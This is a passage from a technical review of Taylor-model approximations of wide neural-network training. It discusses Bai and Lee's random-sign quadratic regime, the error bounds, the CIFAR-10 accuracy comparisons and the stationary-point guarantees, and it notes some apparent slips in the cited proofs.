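Then, with high probability over the starting weights, the weights of the two runs differ by at most O(m^(−k/2)) in Euclidean distance at every time up to t₀. The same order of bound holds for the difference between their outputs on any input of length one. Quadrupling the width therefore halves the bound for the linearised model and quarters it for the quadratic model.

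The proof first shows that no neuron moves far in either run. The argument of Lee and colleagues makes the network's residuals shrink at least as fast as e^{−λt/3}. It covers the Taylor model too, because one can treat that model as a two-layer network whose activation is a polynomial that varies from neuron to neuron. Both have the same tangent kernel at the start. The gradient for a single neuron is at most a constant times 1/√m times the residual, so over the whole run each neuron moves by at most a constant over √m. (The paper gives the same 1/√m for the distance all the neurons travel together. That looks like a slip, since the total movement has to be of order one. The proof needs only the bound for each neuron.)

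Let J be the matrix of first derivatives of the network's outputs on the training inputs, and J^(k) the same matrix for the Taylor model. The Taylor model replaces σ′(w_r·x) with its expansion to order k − 1, which is off by at most a constant times |Δ_r·x|^k. This error is of order m^(−k/2) for every neuron, so its root mean square over the neurons, and therefore ‖J − J^(k)‖, is also of order m^(−k/2).

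Now let D be the distance between the two sets of weights and G the distance between the two vectors of training outputs. The weights in the two runs move at different velocities for three reasons: the derivative matrices differ even at the same weights, the weights themselves differ, and the residuals differ. The same three reasons drive the outputs apart. Adding up the bounds gives

(D + G)′ ≤ c₁(D + G) + c₂ m^(−k/2)

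Both gaps start at zero. Grönwall's inequality, which limits how fast a quantity can grow when its growth rate is at most proportional to its size plus a constant, then gives

D + G ≤ (c₂/c₁) m^(−k/2) (e^{c₁t} − 1)

The power of m is the one in the theorem, but the constant in front can grow exponentially with the training time.

Lee and colleagues avoid this for the linearised model because a fixed kernel keeps pulling the two runs' outputs back together. Bai and colleagues point out that the kernel of a higher-order model moves, and leave the extension to endless training as an open question. Their estimates are nevertheless enough to settle it if one keeps the pull instead of bounding only its size. Let g and g^(k) be the two residual vectors, and K_t and K_t^(k) the two kernels. With a learning rate of one,

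(g − g^(k))′ = −K_t (g − g^(k)) − (K_t − K_t^(k)) g^(k)

In a wide enough network, the eigenvalues of K_t stay above λ/3 throughout training, so G shrinks at a rate of at least λ/3, apart from an added term of at most C(D + m^(−k/2))e^{−λt/3}. The weight gap D grows at a rate of at most B·G plus a similar term, where B bounds the size of the derivative matrices. In the sum D + (3B/λ)G, the terms proportional to G cancel, leaving only terms that decay exponentially. Their total over infinite time is finite, so the weight gap stays of order m^(−k/2) however long training lasts.

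The restriction to gradient flow is harder to remove. Bai and colleagues say their theorem is mostly relevant to the initial stage of practical training, because practical training takes large steps, and with large steps the quadratic model can behave quite differently from the linearised one.

### Random signs and the true size of the error

The bounds above allow every neuron's contribution to have the same sign, but under gradient descent many contributions cancel, as they do in the drift of the kernel. To leading order, the weights of neuron r change by a_r h_r/√m, where h_r depends on the data and the starting weights but not on the sign a_r. The term of order j then contains a_r · a_r^j. If j is odd, this product is 1 and the contributions add up. If j is even, the product is a_r, and a sum of m randomly signed contributions has a size of only about √m.

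| Term | Upper bound | Typical size under gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 1 |
| Quadratic | m^(−1/2) | m^(−1) |
| Cubic | m^(−1) | m^(−1) |
| Quartic | m^(−3/2) | m^(−2) |
| Quintic | m^(−2) | m^(−2) |

The linearised model is typically off by order 1/m rather than 1/√m. For a smooth activation, adding the quadratic term removes part of this error, but the remaining error is typically still of order 1/m because the model omits the cubic term. Reaching order 1/m² requires adding the cubic term as well.

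This count matches a theorem for deep networks. Huang and Yau (2019), in *Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks and Neural Tangent Hierarchy*, observe that the tangent kernel's rate of change depends on a similar kernel of three inputs, whose rate of change depends on one of four inputs, and so on indefinitely. The kernel of r inputs contains derivatives of the output up to order r − 1. They prove that the three-input and four-input kernels are both at most of order 1/m, up to logarithms, for fully connected networks with a smooth activation under gradient flow on the squared loss. The proof also assumes that any small group of training inputs is linearly independent.

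Huang and Yau then cut the chain by freezing the kernel of p inputs at its starting value, for an even p. The outputs on the training data are then off by order m^(−p/2), times a power of the training time, up to a time that grows almost as fast as √m when p is large. Freezing the two-input kernel is the linearised model, so its error is of order 1/m, and freezing the four-input kernel gives 1/m². (For p above two, the chain is not a Taylor model, since it follows outputs and kernels and never the weights.)

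Dyer and Gur-Ari (2019), in *Asymptotics of Wide Networks from Feynman Diagrams*, give an explicit formula for the 1/m change in the kernel, where m is the width, using only the three-input and four-input kernels at the start of training. The formula relies on a rule for counting powers of the width, which they prove in special cases and otherwise conjecture. They checked the rule on networks with three hidden layers, at widths from 128 to 8,192, averaging over 1,000 random initializations. With tanh, a product containing second derivatives of the output scaled as m^−1.01, and one containing third derivatives scaled as m^−0.98. Because both shrink at about the same rate, a model without third derivatives misses part of the leading correction.

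With ReLU or no activation function, however, the average of the third-derivative product fell as m^−2.01, while the second-derivative product still fell roughly as 1/m. For these networks, the quadratic model may capture the whole leading correction on average, except for the part due to ReLU neurons switching on or off.

Guillen, Misof and Gerken (2025), in *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams*, compute these corrections for given inputs and architectures. They also list both kinds of higher-derivative term as necessary for predicting training at order 1/m. With GeLU, a smooth relative of ReLU, their first-order corrections to the average kernel match sampled networks down to widths of about 20. That is encouraging for an expansion in 1/m, but the comparison covers networks only at initialisation, not during training.

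### Computing a Taylor model

Nobody could store the derivatives that appear in these expansions. A network with 447,000 weights, the smallest that Bai and colleagues used, has an output Hessian with about 2 × 10¹¹ entries for each output and input, and about 9 × 10¹⁶ third derivatives. But the Taylor model only needs these derivatives along one direction, the current weight change Δ. Along that direction the output is a function of a single number s, and

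f^(k)(x) = Σ_j (1/j!) · (d/ds)^j f(w₀ + sΔ; x) at s = 0, with j running from 0 to k.

A Jacobian-vector product computes the first derivative in s by carrying a value and its derivative together through the layers, so it needs no large matrix. Applying the same operation to its own result gives the second derivative, and further nesting gives higher ones. In the one-weight example f(w) = e^w, the function of s is e^{sΔ}, its first two derivatives at zero are Δ and Δ², and the quadratic model is 1 + Δ + Δ²/2. Ordinary backpropagation through the nested computation then gives the gradient for training.

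For ReLU networks, the procedure uses the derivatives on whichever side of the kink each neuron starts. A ReLU network with L layers of weights and no normalisation is a polynomial of degree L in its weights as long as no neuron switches between active and inactive. The error in an expansion of order L therefore comes only from neurons switching.

### The CIFAR-10 experiments

In 2020 Bai and colleagues tested Taylor models of order one to four on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images in ten classes. They used two four-layer convolutional networks (CNNs), with widths of 128 and 512 channels, and two 16-layer wide residual networks (WideResNets). For each architecture they chose the largest learning rate at which the full network trained stably, and divided it by ten twice during training. Each Taylor model started from the same weights as the full network and trained on the same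 batches of images with the same random crops and flips, so any difference came from the expansion. The table gives the final accuracy on test images.

| Architecture | Linearised | Quadratic | Cubic | Quartic | Full network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thin CNN | 41.3% | 61.6% | 69.3% | 71.8% | 81.6% |
| Thick CNN | 49.0% | 70.1% | 75.3% | 76.2% | 85.9% |
| Thin WideResNet | 50.2% | 65.8% | 72.6% | 75.6% | 88.1% |
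| Thick WideResNet | 55.3% | 71.7% | 76.9% | 78.7% | 91.7% |

The quadratic term improves the Taylor model far more than any higher-order term. In the thin CNN, it closes half of the 40-point gap between the linearised model and the full network. Each later order adds less than half as much as the one before. If the gains kept shrinking at the same rate, the thin CNN's expansion would level off near 73%, more than eight points below the full network. Bai and colleagues leave open what happens as the order goes to infinity.

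They also measured agreement between two models by the cosine of the angle between the changes each undergoes in training. A cosine of 1 means the changes point in the same direction, and 0 means they are perpendicular. For the outputs of the thin CNN on the test images, the cosine between the full network and the cubic or quartic model stayed above 0.8 throughout training. Even at a cosine of 0.83, the part of the full network's change that is perpendicular to the Taylor model's change is more than half as long as the full change.

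The weights agree much less. In a further run of 80 epochs (passes through the training images) at a constant learning rate, the cosine between the Taylor model's weight change and the full network's was 0.031 for the linearised model, 0.058 for the quadratic and 0.079 for the quartic. Two random directions in so many dimensions would have a cosine of about 0.0015, so the weight changes are more aligned than chance would produce, but the Taylor models still reach their outputs with very different weights from the full network's. They are better at predicting how far each layer's weights move, and the quartic model reproduced the pattern across layers much more closely than the linearised one.

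These runs fall outside the theorem's conditions in almost every respect. The networks are deep and use the cross-entropy loss, and training takes large, noisy steps. The theorem also uses the NTK parameterisation, in which the weights start at order one and the network contains explicit factors of 1/√m. Bai and colleagues used the standard parameterisation, which has small starting weights and no such factors. Lee and colleagues show that the two train identically with suitably adjusted learning rates, and that a standard rate corresponds to an NTK rate larger by a factor of about the width. At 128 channels, a standard rate of 0.1 is comparable to an NTK rate of around 13.

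Width had little effect in this regime. With other settings unchanged, going from 128 to 512 channels raised the cosine similarity between the quadratic model's outputs and the full network's only from 0.782 to 0.791, and the accuracy gap between the two grew from 14 to 17 points. Under the theorem's conditions, the same increase in width would reduce the bound on the quadratic model's error by a factor of four.

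A lower learning rate or the NTK parameterisation helped much more. Bai and colleagues trained the thin CNN for 100 epochs in three ways. This table shows the cosine between each Taylor model's output changes and those of the full network.

| Setting | Cosine, linearised | Cosine, quadratic | Cosine, quartic | Accuracy, quadratic | Accuracy, full network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, rate 0.1 | 0.605 | 0.803 | 0.867 | 59.9% | 77.5% |
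| Standard, rate 0.01 | 0.604 | 0.853 | 0.926 | 49.0% | 58.8% |
| NTK, rate 0.1 | 0.919 | 0.987 | 0.992 | 31.8% | 32.6% |

In the last row the quadratic model follows the network almost perfectly, but the network has learned very little, given that guessing would score 10%. The experiments therefore support the theorem where its conditions roughly hold, but these networks don't perform well under those conditions. The best result that Bai and colleagues cite for a linearised network of finite width shows the same trade-off. That network reached about 65% on CIFAR-10 using the NTK parameterisation, and the full network reached only about 70% under the same settings.

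### Moving the expansion point

In the closest recent test, from 2026, Meterez and colleagues kept the expansion of the outputs at first order and moved the point of expansion instead. They trained a language model with 150 million parameters and saved its weights after every tenth of the run. From each saved point, they continued training for another tenth of the run on the model linearised there. They cite higher-order Taylor models as a complementary approach.

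When expanded around the weights saved 10% or 20% of the way through training, the linearised model predicted the fall in the true loss to within 10% for at most 0.3% of the run, at all three batch sizes tested. When expanded around the weights saved at 90%, it stayed within that tolerance for the rest of the run. Taylorised training expands around the initial weights and has to approximate the whole run from there. Higher-order terms have the most error to correct early in training, but Meterez and colleagues did not add them.

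## Random signs that make the quadratic term dominate

The quadratic term reaches order one only if each neuron moves by about m^(−1/4), much further than in ordinary training. But moves of that size can make the linear term as large as m^(1/4), which would dominate the other terms. Bai and Lee remove the linear term by multiplying each neuron's weight change by a random sign.

Let s_r be +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently for each neuron, and give neuron r the weights w_{0,r} + s_r Δ_r. The linear term of the expansion becomes

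f^L(x) = (1/√m) Σ_r a_r σ′(w_{0,r}·x) s_r (Δ_r·x)

The quadratic term f^Q contains each Δ_r squared, and s_r² = 1, so f^Q is the same for every draw of the signs. The linear term is now a sum of m randomly signed numbers, each of size about m^(−1/4). The sum is about √m·m^(−1/4) in size, and the factor 1/√m reduces it to m^(−1/4). The table gives the orders of magnitude, ignoring constants, when every neuron moves by m^(−1/4).

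| Term | Without random signs | With random signs | Values at m = 10⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | up to m^(1/4) | m^(−1/4) | 100 without, 0.01 with |
| Quadratic | up to 1 | up to 1 | 1 |
| Cubic and higher | at most m^(−1/4) | at most m^(−1/4) | 0.01 |

The quadratic term reaches order one only if the neurons with a_r = +1 move differently from those with a_r = −1, because otherwise their contributions cancel. The signs a_r are a fixed part of the network, while the signs s_r are redrawn throughout training.

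### The randomised loss

Bai and Lee train the weight changes Δ on the randomised loss, which averages the ordinary training loss over all draws of the signs:

L(Δ) = E_s [ (1/n) Σ_i ℓ(f(w₀ + sΔ; x_i), y_i) ]

Here sΔ means that each Δ_r is multiplied by its own sign s_r. Drawing new random signs at each step and differentiating the loss for that draw gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the average loss, so there is no need to compute the average over all 2^m sign patterns, which would be infeasible.

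Replacing any Δ_r by −Δ_r doesn't change the randomised loss, unlike the ordinary loss, because s_r is as likely to be +1 as −1. The gradient of the randomised loss at the starting point Δ = 0 is therefore zero, and gradient descent on the full average would never move. Training needs some noise to leave this point, so Bai and Lee propose noisy stochastic gradient descent.

The quadratic regime also needs a larger learning rate than the linear regime. The gradient for a single neuron is at most of order 1/√m, or 0.0001 at m = 10⁸, so moving a neuron by 0.01 within a few steps takes a learning rate of about 100. Bai and Lee's argument holds for rates up to order m^(1/4), whereas the linear regime requires rates of order one.

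### The origin of the signs

The random-sign technique goes back to Allen-Zhu, Li and Liang's *Learning and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks, Going Beyond Two Layers* (2018). They study a ReLU network with two hidden layers and train the weights entering both. Let W be the matrix of changes to the weights entering the first hidden layer, and V the matrix of changes to the weights between the two hidden layers. Each neuron in the first hidden layer gets one random sign, which multiplies the changes to both its incoming and outgoing weights.

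Any part of the output that contains only W or only V is then multiplied by the sign once and averages to zero. The part that contains the product of V and W is multiplied by the sign twice, so the signs cancel and it remains. It equals a_r D_v V D_w W x, where a_r is now the vector of output weights for output r, and D_v and D_w are diagonal matrices of zeros and ones that mark which ReLU neurons were active at the start. Allen-Zhu and colleagues describe this as a second-order version of the tangent kernel approximation.

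They compare the random signs to dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training. They prove their learning guarantee both with and without the signs in the training objective. When the objective omits the signs, they appear only in the analysis, as a random direction in which the loss falls, and the number of training examples the proof requires grows as m^(3/2). When the objective includes them, that number grows only as a power of log m, because the network stays close enough to its quadratic approximation for a sharper argument to apply.

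"Close enough" is an asymptotic statement here. With the layer widths and parameters that Allen-Zhu and colleagues choose, one term in their error bound shrinks as slowly as m^(−0.001). In Bai and Lee's two-layer setting, the error bound shrinks as m^(−1/4), and the proof is short enough to follow in full.

### What each condition is for

Bai and Lee's comparison between the network and f^Q requires four conditions, the first three of which come from the set-up described earlier. The paired starting weights make the untrained output f₀ exactly zero. The Gaussian starting weights, with variance 1/B_x² for inputs of length B_x, keep σ′ and σ″ at a typical size of one. The Lipschitz second derivative of the activation bounds the cubic and higher terms. The fourth condition is a bound on the (2,4)-norm, ‖Δ‖_{2,4} = (Σ_r ‖Δ_r‖⁴)^(1/4), which limits how far the neurons move.

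Without the pairing, the network would start with a random output of order one that f^Q does not contain. *Simple and Effective Regularization Methods for Training on Noisily Labeled Data* (2019) uses the same idea for a different reason. According to the paper, an infinitely wide network with a non-zero initial output learns as if its labels contained added correlated Gaussian noise. The paper takes the difference of two networks with identical starting weights, as Chizat and colleagues do in their two-layer experiments.

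In deeper networks, duplicating only the neurons of the last hidden layer and giving the copies opposite output weights makes the initial output zero, but it also changes the tangent kernel, because the copies' gradients cancel in the layers they share below. Very small starting weights do not solve the problem either. *A type of generalization error induced by initialization in deep neural networks* (2019) points out that they can shrink the kernel and slow training, and proposes an antisymmetric initialisation that leaves the kernel unchanged. The gradients do not cancel this way in Bai and Lee's network, because it has no trained layer below the paired neurons and each partner has its own trainable weights.

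ReLU fails the Lipschitz condition, and this is more than a technicality. Its quadratic Taylor term is zero, but moves of m^(−1/4) with random signs produce an output that the Taylor term misses entirely. Take a neuron whose starting value z = w_{0,r}·x lies within δ of the kink, and move it by +δ or −δ with equal probability. Its average output rises by (δ − |z|)/2. Averaged over a Gaussian z, the rise is about 0.2δ² per neuron. If only the neurons with a_r = +1 move, each by δ = m^(−1/4), the network's output rises by

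(1/√m) · (m/2) · 0.2/√m = 0.1

at every width. The quadratic model would predict zero.

Allen-Zhu and colleagues can use ReLU because their quadratic term comes from multiplying the changes in two layers and needs no curvature in the activation. They handle the kinks by adding small Gaussian noise to the weights, which makes the loss averaged over that noise smooth. They warn against treating ReLU's second derivative as zero just because it is zero almost everywhere, since the same reasoning would imply that every piecewise linear function is convex.

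The (2,4)-norm suits the problem because f^Q depends on the squares of the distances the neurons move, so the sum of the fourth powers of these distances controls it. If every neuron moves by m^(−1/4), the norm is 1 at any width. The Euclidean distance is then m^(1/4), or 100 at m = 10⁸, compared with order one in the linear regime. If only one neuron moves, a norm of 1 means that it moves by 1, which changes the output by only about 1/√m.

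To keep the norm bounded during training, Bai and Lee add a penalty λ‖Δ‖⁸_{2,4} to the loss, though they note that any power above the fourth would work. Allen-Zhu and colleagues, who penalise the fourth power, tested whether using the (2,4)-norm matters in practice. They trained three-layer networks on a synthetic regression problem, once with the (2,4)-norm and once with ordinary weight decay, which penalises the Euclidean norm. The test errors were about the same, and the weight changes were spread about as evenly over the neurons. At least on that problem, training spreads the changes without a (2,4)-norm penalty.

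### Bounding the gap between the two losses

Let L^Q(Δ) be the training loss when f^Q alone replaces the network's output. To compare it with the randomised loss, take inputs of length one and write B for ‖Δ‖_{2,4}. Since f₀ is zero, the network's output for a given draw of the signs is

f = f^Q + f^L + R

where R is the remainder. Only f^L and R depend on the signs. The three steps below bound each piece. The constants are for the activation max(t, 0)³/6, whose second derivative, max(t, 0), has Lipschitz constant 1.

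**The quadratic term.** The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality separates the activation from the weight changes:

|f^Q| ≤ (1/(2√m)) (Σ_r σ″(w_{0,r}·x)²)^(1/2) (Σ_r (Δ_r·x)⁴)^(1/2)

The last factor is at most B². The sum of σ″² is about m/2, because σ″ is zero for half the neurons and the square of a standard Gaussian averages one. So |f^Q| is at most about 0.35B², regardless of width.

**The linear term.** Each s_r has mean zero, so f^L does too. The signs are independent, so the products of different neurons' contributions also average to zero, and the variance is

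E_s[(f^L)²] = (1/m) Σ_r σ′(w_{0,r}·x)² (Δ_r·x)²

Cauchy–Schwarz now gives an upper bound of about 1.8B²/√m, where 1.8 is approximately the square root of 3.28, the average of σ′⁴ for this activation.

For every draw of the signs, the remainder satisfies |R| ≤ (1/(6√m)) Σ_r |Δ_r·x|³. If the weight change has (2,4)-norm B, the sum of cubes is at most m^(1/4)B³, which it reaches when every neuron moves by the same amount. So |R| ≤ (B³/6) m^(−1/4).

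The averages of σ″² and σ′⁴ depend only on the starting weights, so the bounds hold for all weight changes Δ at once. This matters because the Δ that training produces depends on both the data and the starting weights.

It remains to pass from outputs to losses. Bai and Lee assume a loss that is convex in the output, with a slope and a second derivative of at most one in size. The logistic loss qualifies, and the squared loss does not, because its slope grows without limit. Since the slope is at most one, dropping R changes the loss by at most |R|. Next, expand the loss to second order around f^Q:

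ℓ(f^Q + f^L) ≤ ℓ(f^Q) + ℓ′(f^Q) f^L + ½(f^L)²

Convexity also gives a matching lower bound without the last term. Average over the signs. Because f^Q does not depend on them, the middle term has mean zero, and the linear term costs only half its variance:

|L(Δ) − L^Q(Δ)| ≤ (B³/6) m^(−1/4) + 0.9 B²/√m

At m = 10⁸ and B = 1, this is 0.0017 + 0.0001, or about 0.002.

Bai and Lee state a bound of the same form, but their printed proof does not quite establish it. The proof bounds the gap by the average of |f^L + R| and then, by Cauchy–Schwarz, by the root mean square of f^L + R. The linear term should therefore contribute the square root of its variance, which is of order m^(−1/4), but the last line omits the square root and uses the variance itself, of order m^(−1/2). The second-order expansion above restores the stated bound. The same error recurs in the paper's bounds on gradients and Hessians,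 where this repair also requires a bounded third derivative of the loss. Without that condition, the gap there still goes to zero as m grows, but the proof needs a larger width.

The constants in the paper are also much larger, because Bai and Lee want bounds that hold for every input of the given length, so that the bounds carry over to unseen data. They replace the averages of σ″² and σ′⁴ with worst cases over all neurons and inputs, where |w_{0,r}·x| can reach about √d for inputs of dimension d. The variance bound then becomes d²B²/√m, up to logarithms. For CIFAR-10 images, which have d = 3,072, the bound falls below one only at widths above d⁴, or about 9 × 10¹³. For a fixed set of training inputs, averaging avoids the factor of d².

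In either version, the remainder grows as B³ and shrinks as m^(−1/4), so doubling the (2,4)-norm multiplies the width needed for a given accuracy by 2¹², or 4,096. A weak penalty on the norm can therefore require a much wider network.

For smoother activations, the rate in m is pessimistic. If σ has a bounded fourth derivative, we can separate the cubic term from R. Its sign factor is s_r³ = s_r, so it averages to zero as the linear term does, and its variance is of order B⁶/m. The terms left in R are of order B⁴/√m. The whole gap between the losses then shrinks as 1/√m, which is 0.0001 at m = 10⁸. Tanh has a bounded fourth derivative, but it falls outside Bai and Lee's assumptions, which also require |σ′(t)| ≤ Ct².

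All these bounds apply to the loss averaged over the signs. A network in use has one set of signs, and its output on a given input typically differs from f^Q by around m^(−1/4). Allen-Zhu and colleagues draw one set at random when training ends and keep it.

### Suppressing the linear term without random signs

The theorem describes a network whose training objective is altered to make the linear term vanish, and nobody trains networks this way. Nichani, Bai and Lee (2022), in *Identifying good directions to escape the NTK regime*, acknowledge that the earlier method used the randomisation to "artificially delete" that term. Deleting it also loses the linear term's ability to fit general low-degree polynomials well.

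Their alternative keeps the ordinary network and loss and adds penalties on the harmful part of f^L. It uses random signs only in the proof that good weights exist. If all the weight changes are written as one long vector, the mean square of f^L over random inputs is a quadratic function of that vector, with eigenvalues that average about 1/m, ignoring the input dimension. A random vector of length m^(1/4) therefore gives a mean square of about (1/m)·√m = 1/√m, and a linear term of about m^(−1/4), the same as in the table. Random signs make the direction of a given set of weight changes sufficiently random without changing f^Q. Since the loss is low on average over the signs, at least one choice of signs must achieve a low loss, and training does not have to draw signs to find it.

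An experiment by Nichani and colleagues suggests that the linear term raises the test error unless it is penalised. They trained the sum f^L + f^Q, with 10,000 neurons, on 1,000 examples of a function that is part linear and part quadratic in 100 input variables. The model fitted the training data almost perfectly whether or not they penalised the linear term. With little or no penalty, however, the part of f^L that the penalty targets grew large, and the test error levelled off near 0.6, compared with around 0.2 under a strong penalty.

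*Towards Understanding Hierarchical Learning* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2020) instead trains f^Q directly, with inputs from a fixed random network and the fourth power of the (2,4)-norm as a penalty. This needs neither random signs nor paired neurons, because the model has no f₀ or f^L to cancel. But the results apply only to the surrogate. The remainder bound above would not connect it to a real network, because the second derivative of the activation, max(t, 0)²/2, jumps at zero.

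### Making a higher-order term dominate

Random signs work because their first moment is zero and their second is not. Bai and Lee extend this to the term of any order k. Take a pair of neurons with the same starting weights and opposite output signs, and let both move along the same vector v_r, the first by z₊v_r and the second by z₋v_r, where z₊ and z₋ are random numbers. The pair's contribution to the term of order j is proportional to

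(z₊^j − z₋^j) (v_r·x)^j

If the distributions of z₊ and z₋ have the same moments up to order k − 1, and the k-th moment of z₊ is larger by one, then every term below order k has mean zero and the term of order k has a nonzero mean.

The moves must be of size m^(−1/(2k)) for the k-th term to reach order one, since (1/√m)·m·(m^(−1/(2k)))^k = 1. A term of lower order j sums contributions with mean zero, so its size is about m^(−j/(2k)). The terms above order k do not cancel in general, and the largest is of order m^(−1/(2k)). The total error is therefore of order m^(−1/(2k)), which for k = 2 gives the m^(−1/4) found above.

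Suitable distributions are easy to construct. The table gives an example for each of the first three cases, with the order of the error.

| Order k | z₊ | z₋ | Error at m = 10⁸ | Width for an error of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | ±1, equally likely | 0 | 0.01 | 10⁸ |
| 3 | 1.26 with probability 1/3, −0.63 with probability 2/3 | minus an independent draw of z₊ | 0.046 | 10¹² |
| 4 | ±√2 with probability 1/4 each, otherwise 0 | ±1, equally likely | 0.1 | 10¹⁶ |

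Each further order multiplies the required width by 10,000. Higher orders have some statistical advantages, but for k above two, Bai and Lee show only that such networks exist, how well the k-th term generalises and which polynomials it can represent. They do not prove that training would find the right weights. They also leave for future work a proof that some fixed, non-random set of weights brings the network close to its k-th order term on average over the inputs.

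## What closeness to the quadratic model implies at stationary points

With random signs, the randomised loss L of a wide network is close in value to L^Q, the loss of the quadratic term alone. But training stops where the gradient is zero, and two functions can be close in value everywhere and still have very different stationary points.

The quadratic ½w² has one stationary point, at w = 0. Adding 0.01·sin(100w) changes its value by at most 0.01 but its second derivative by up to 100. The derivative of the sum is w + cos(100w), so the sum has 63 stationary points between −1 and 1, of which 32 are local minima. The highest of these minima, at w ≈ 0.976, has a value of 0.474, while the lowest value of the function is about −0.01.

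Adding a slower ripple, 0.01·sin(5w), changes the second derivative by at most 0.25, so the sum stays convex and has a single minimum. If the gradients of two losses differ by at most e₁ and their Hessians by at most e₂, a second-order stationary point of one is an approximate second-order stationary point of the other, with a gradient of at most e₁ and no Hessian eigenvalue below −e₂. This only helps if the surrogate has no bad approximate second-order stationary points, so Bai and Lee first study L^Q and then carry the result over to the network.

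### Why the quadratic loss has no bad minima

L^Q is convex in the outputs but not in the weight change Δ, because f^Q contains squares of Δ. With many neurons, convexity in the outputs is nearly as useful as convexity in Δ would be.

Suppose that some weight change Δ⋆ gives the quadratic model a low loss, which Bai and Lee call OPT. Starting from any other Δ, draw new random signs s′_r and move neuron r to

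Δ_r(t) = √(1 − t²) Δ_r + t s′_r Δ⋆_r

Because f^Q is quadratic in the weight change, its output along this path is

f^Q(Δ(t)) = (1 − t²) f^Q(Δ) + t² f^Q(Δ⋆) + t√(1 − t²) c

c = (1/√m) Σ_r a_r σ″(w_{0,r}·x) s′_r (Δ_r·x)(Δ⋆_r·x)

Apart from the cross term c, the output on each example moves in a straight line from its present value to the value that the good model gives. A convex loss on such a line is at most the weighted average of its values at the two ends. The cross term has mean zero over the signs, and since the loss has a second derivative of at most one, it costs no more than half its variance. Writing V for that variance, averaged over the examples,

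E_{s′} L^Q(Δ(t)) ≤ (1 − t²) L^Q(Δ) + t² OPT + ½t² V

If L^Q(Δ) is above OPT + V/2, then for every small t at least one choice of signs lowers the loss, so Δ is not a local minimum.

V is small in a wide network. If every neuron moves by m^(−1/4) in both Δ and Δ⋆, the square of each product in c is of order 1/m. The m squares sum to order 1, and the squared prefactor 1/√m then makes V of order 1/m. For general weight changes with (2,4)-norms B and B⋆, and inputs of length one, Bai and Lee bound V by dB²B⋆²/m, up to constants and logarithms. The input dimension d enters the bound through the largest value of σ″ over the neurons.

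Taking the second derivative of the path at t = 0 gives a statement about gradients and Hessians. Write ∇²L[v, v] for the second derivative of L along v. For small t the path is Δ + t s′Δ⋆ − ½t²Δ, so

E_{s′} ∇²L^Q(Δ)[s′Δ⋆, s′Δ⋆] ≤ ⟨∇L^Q(Δ), Δ⟩ − 2(L^Q(Δ) − OPT) + V

Bai and Lee derive this, their Lemma 1, by differentiating the loss twice. At a second-order stationary point, the gradient term is zero and the left side cannot be negative, so L^Q(Δ) ≤ OPT + V/2.

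For example, the gradient and V are both zero at the starting point Δ = 0. With the logistic loss, the untrained network has a loss of 0.693. If a good quadratic model reaches a loss of 0.1, the inequality implies that the average second derivative along s′Δ⋆ is at most −1.19. The starting point is therefore a saddle from which the loss falls in some direction.

### From the quadratic loss to the network

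The inequality in Lemma 1 contains only two derivatives, the slope along Δ and the average curvature along s′Δ⋆. Bai and Lee bound the gap in each, so the lemma can be carried over to the randomised loss without requiring the whole gradient and Hessian to match.

The slope is the subject of their Lemma 13. Along Δ, the quadratic model's output changes at the rate 2f^Q. The network's output changes at the rate f^L + 2f^Q plus a Taylor error of order B³m^(−1/4). For inputs of length one, the slopes of the two losses differ by at most

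(dB + √d B⁵ + B³) m^(−1/4) + d^(5/2) B⁴ m^(−1/2)

up to constants and logarithms. The first term comes from f^L and the third from the Taylor error. The others arise because the slope of ℓ at the network's output differs from its slope at f^Q.

The curvature in Lemma 14 has two parts. The Gauss-Newton part squares the output's first derivative, so it is never negative. Along Δ⋆ without signs, that derivative can be as large as m^(1/4). Its square is then 10,000 at m = 10⁸, which would outweigh any negative curvature. Along s′Δ⋆, however, the contributions of different neurons mostly cancel, and the average square is of order 1/√m, or 0.0001 at the same m, times a factor that depends on d. This leaves the second part, the slope of ℓ times the output's second derivative. That second derivative is about 2f^Q(Δ⋆) in both losses, with an error of order m^(−1/4).

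So escaping a bad point depends on the part of the Hessian that the Gauss-Newton matrix leaves out. The signs s′ are used to find a direction in which the Gauss-Newton part is small. They appear only in the analysis and are separate from the signs s in the training objective.

Theorem 2 combines the two lemmas with the closeness of the values. Suppose that Δ⋆ has (2,4)-norm at most B. If the network is wide enough, every Δ of norm at most B satisfies

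E_{s′} ∇²L(Δ)[s′Δ⋆, s′Δ⋆] ≤ ⟨∇L(Δ), Δ⟩ − 2(L(Δ) − OPT) + ε

where ε is a tolerance between 0 and 1. Every second-order stationary point of the randomised loss in that ball therefore has L ≤ OPT + ε/2. For inputs of length one, the required width is a constant times

(B¹² + d⁴B⁴ + d²B²⁰) ε⁻⁴ + d⁵B⁸ ε⁻²

With d = 10, B = 1 and ε = 0.1, this is (1 + 10⁴ + 10²)·10⁴ + 10⁵·10², or about 1.1 × 10⁸ neurons, ignoring constants and logarithms. Such a network has more than a billion trained weights for ten-dimensional inputs. The table shows how the number of neurons changes with each quantity.

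| Input dimension d | Norm B | Tolerance ε | Neurons, before constants and logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 × 10⁸ |
| 10 | 1 | 0.01 | 1.0 × 10¹² |
| 10 | 2 | 0.1 | 1.1 × 10¹² |
| 3,072 | 1 | 0.1 | 2.8 × 10¹⁹ |

Some of this comes from a loose bound in the proof. The largest term in the first row, d⁴B⁴ε⁻⁴, comes from the dB in Lemma 13, where the proof bounds the average of ℓ′(f)·f^L by the root mean square of f^L, which is of order m^(−1/4). But ℓ′(f^Q) does not depend on the signs and f^L averages to zero over them, so subtracting ℓ′(f^Q)·f^L leaves the average unchanged. The remainder, (ℓ′(f) − ℓ′(f^Q))·f^L, is of order m^(−1/2). Using this bound changes the factor ε⁻⁴ in that term to ε⁻² and reduces the first row to about 1.2 × 10⁷.

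### How precisely an algorithm must locate the point

Suppose that an algorithm stops at an approximate second-order stationary point, with a gradient of norm at most g and no Hessian eigenvalue below −δ. The inequality in Theorem 2 then gives

L(Δ) ≤ OPT + ½(ε + g‖Δ‖ + δ‖Δ⋆‖²)

The norms here are Euclidean, so both can reach 100 at m = 10⁸ even when the (2,4)-norms are 1. At that size, g must be at most 0.001 and δ at most 0.00001 for each to add no more than 0.05 to the loss.

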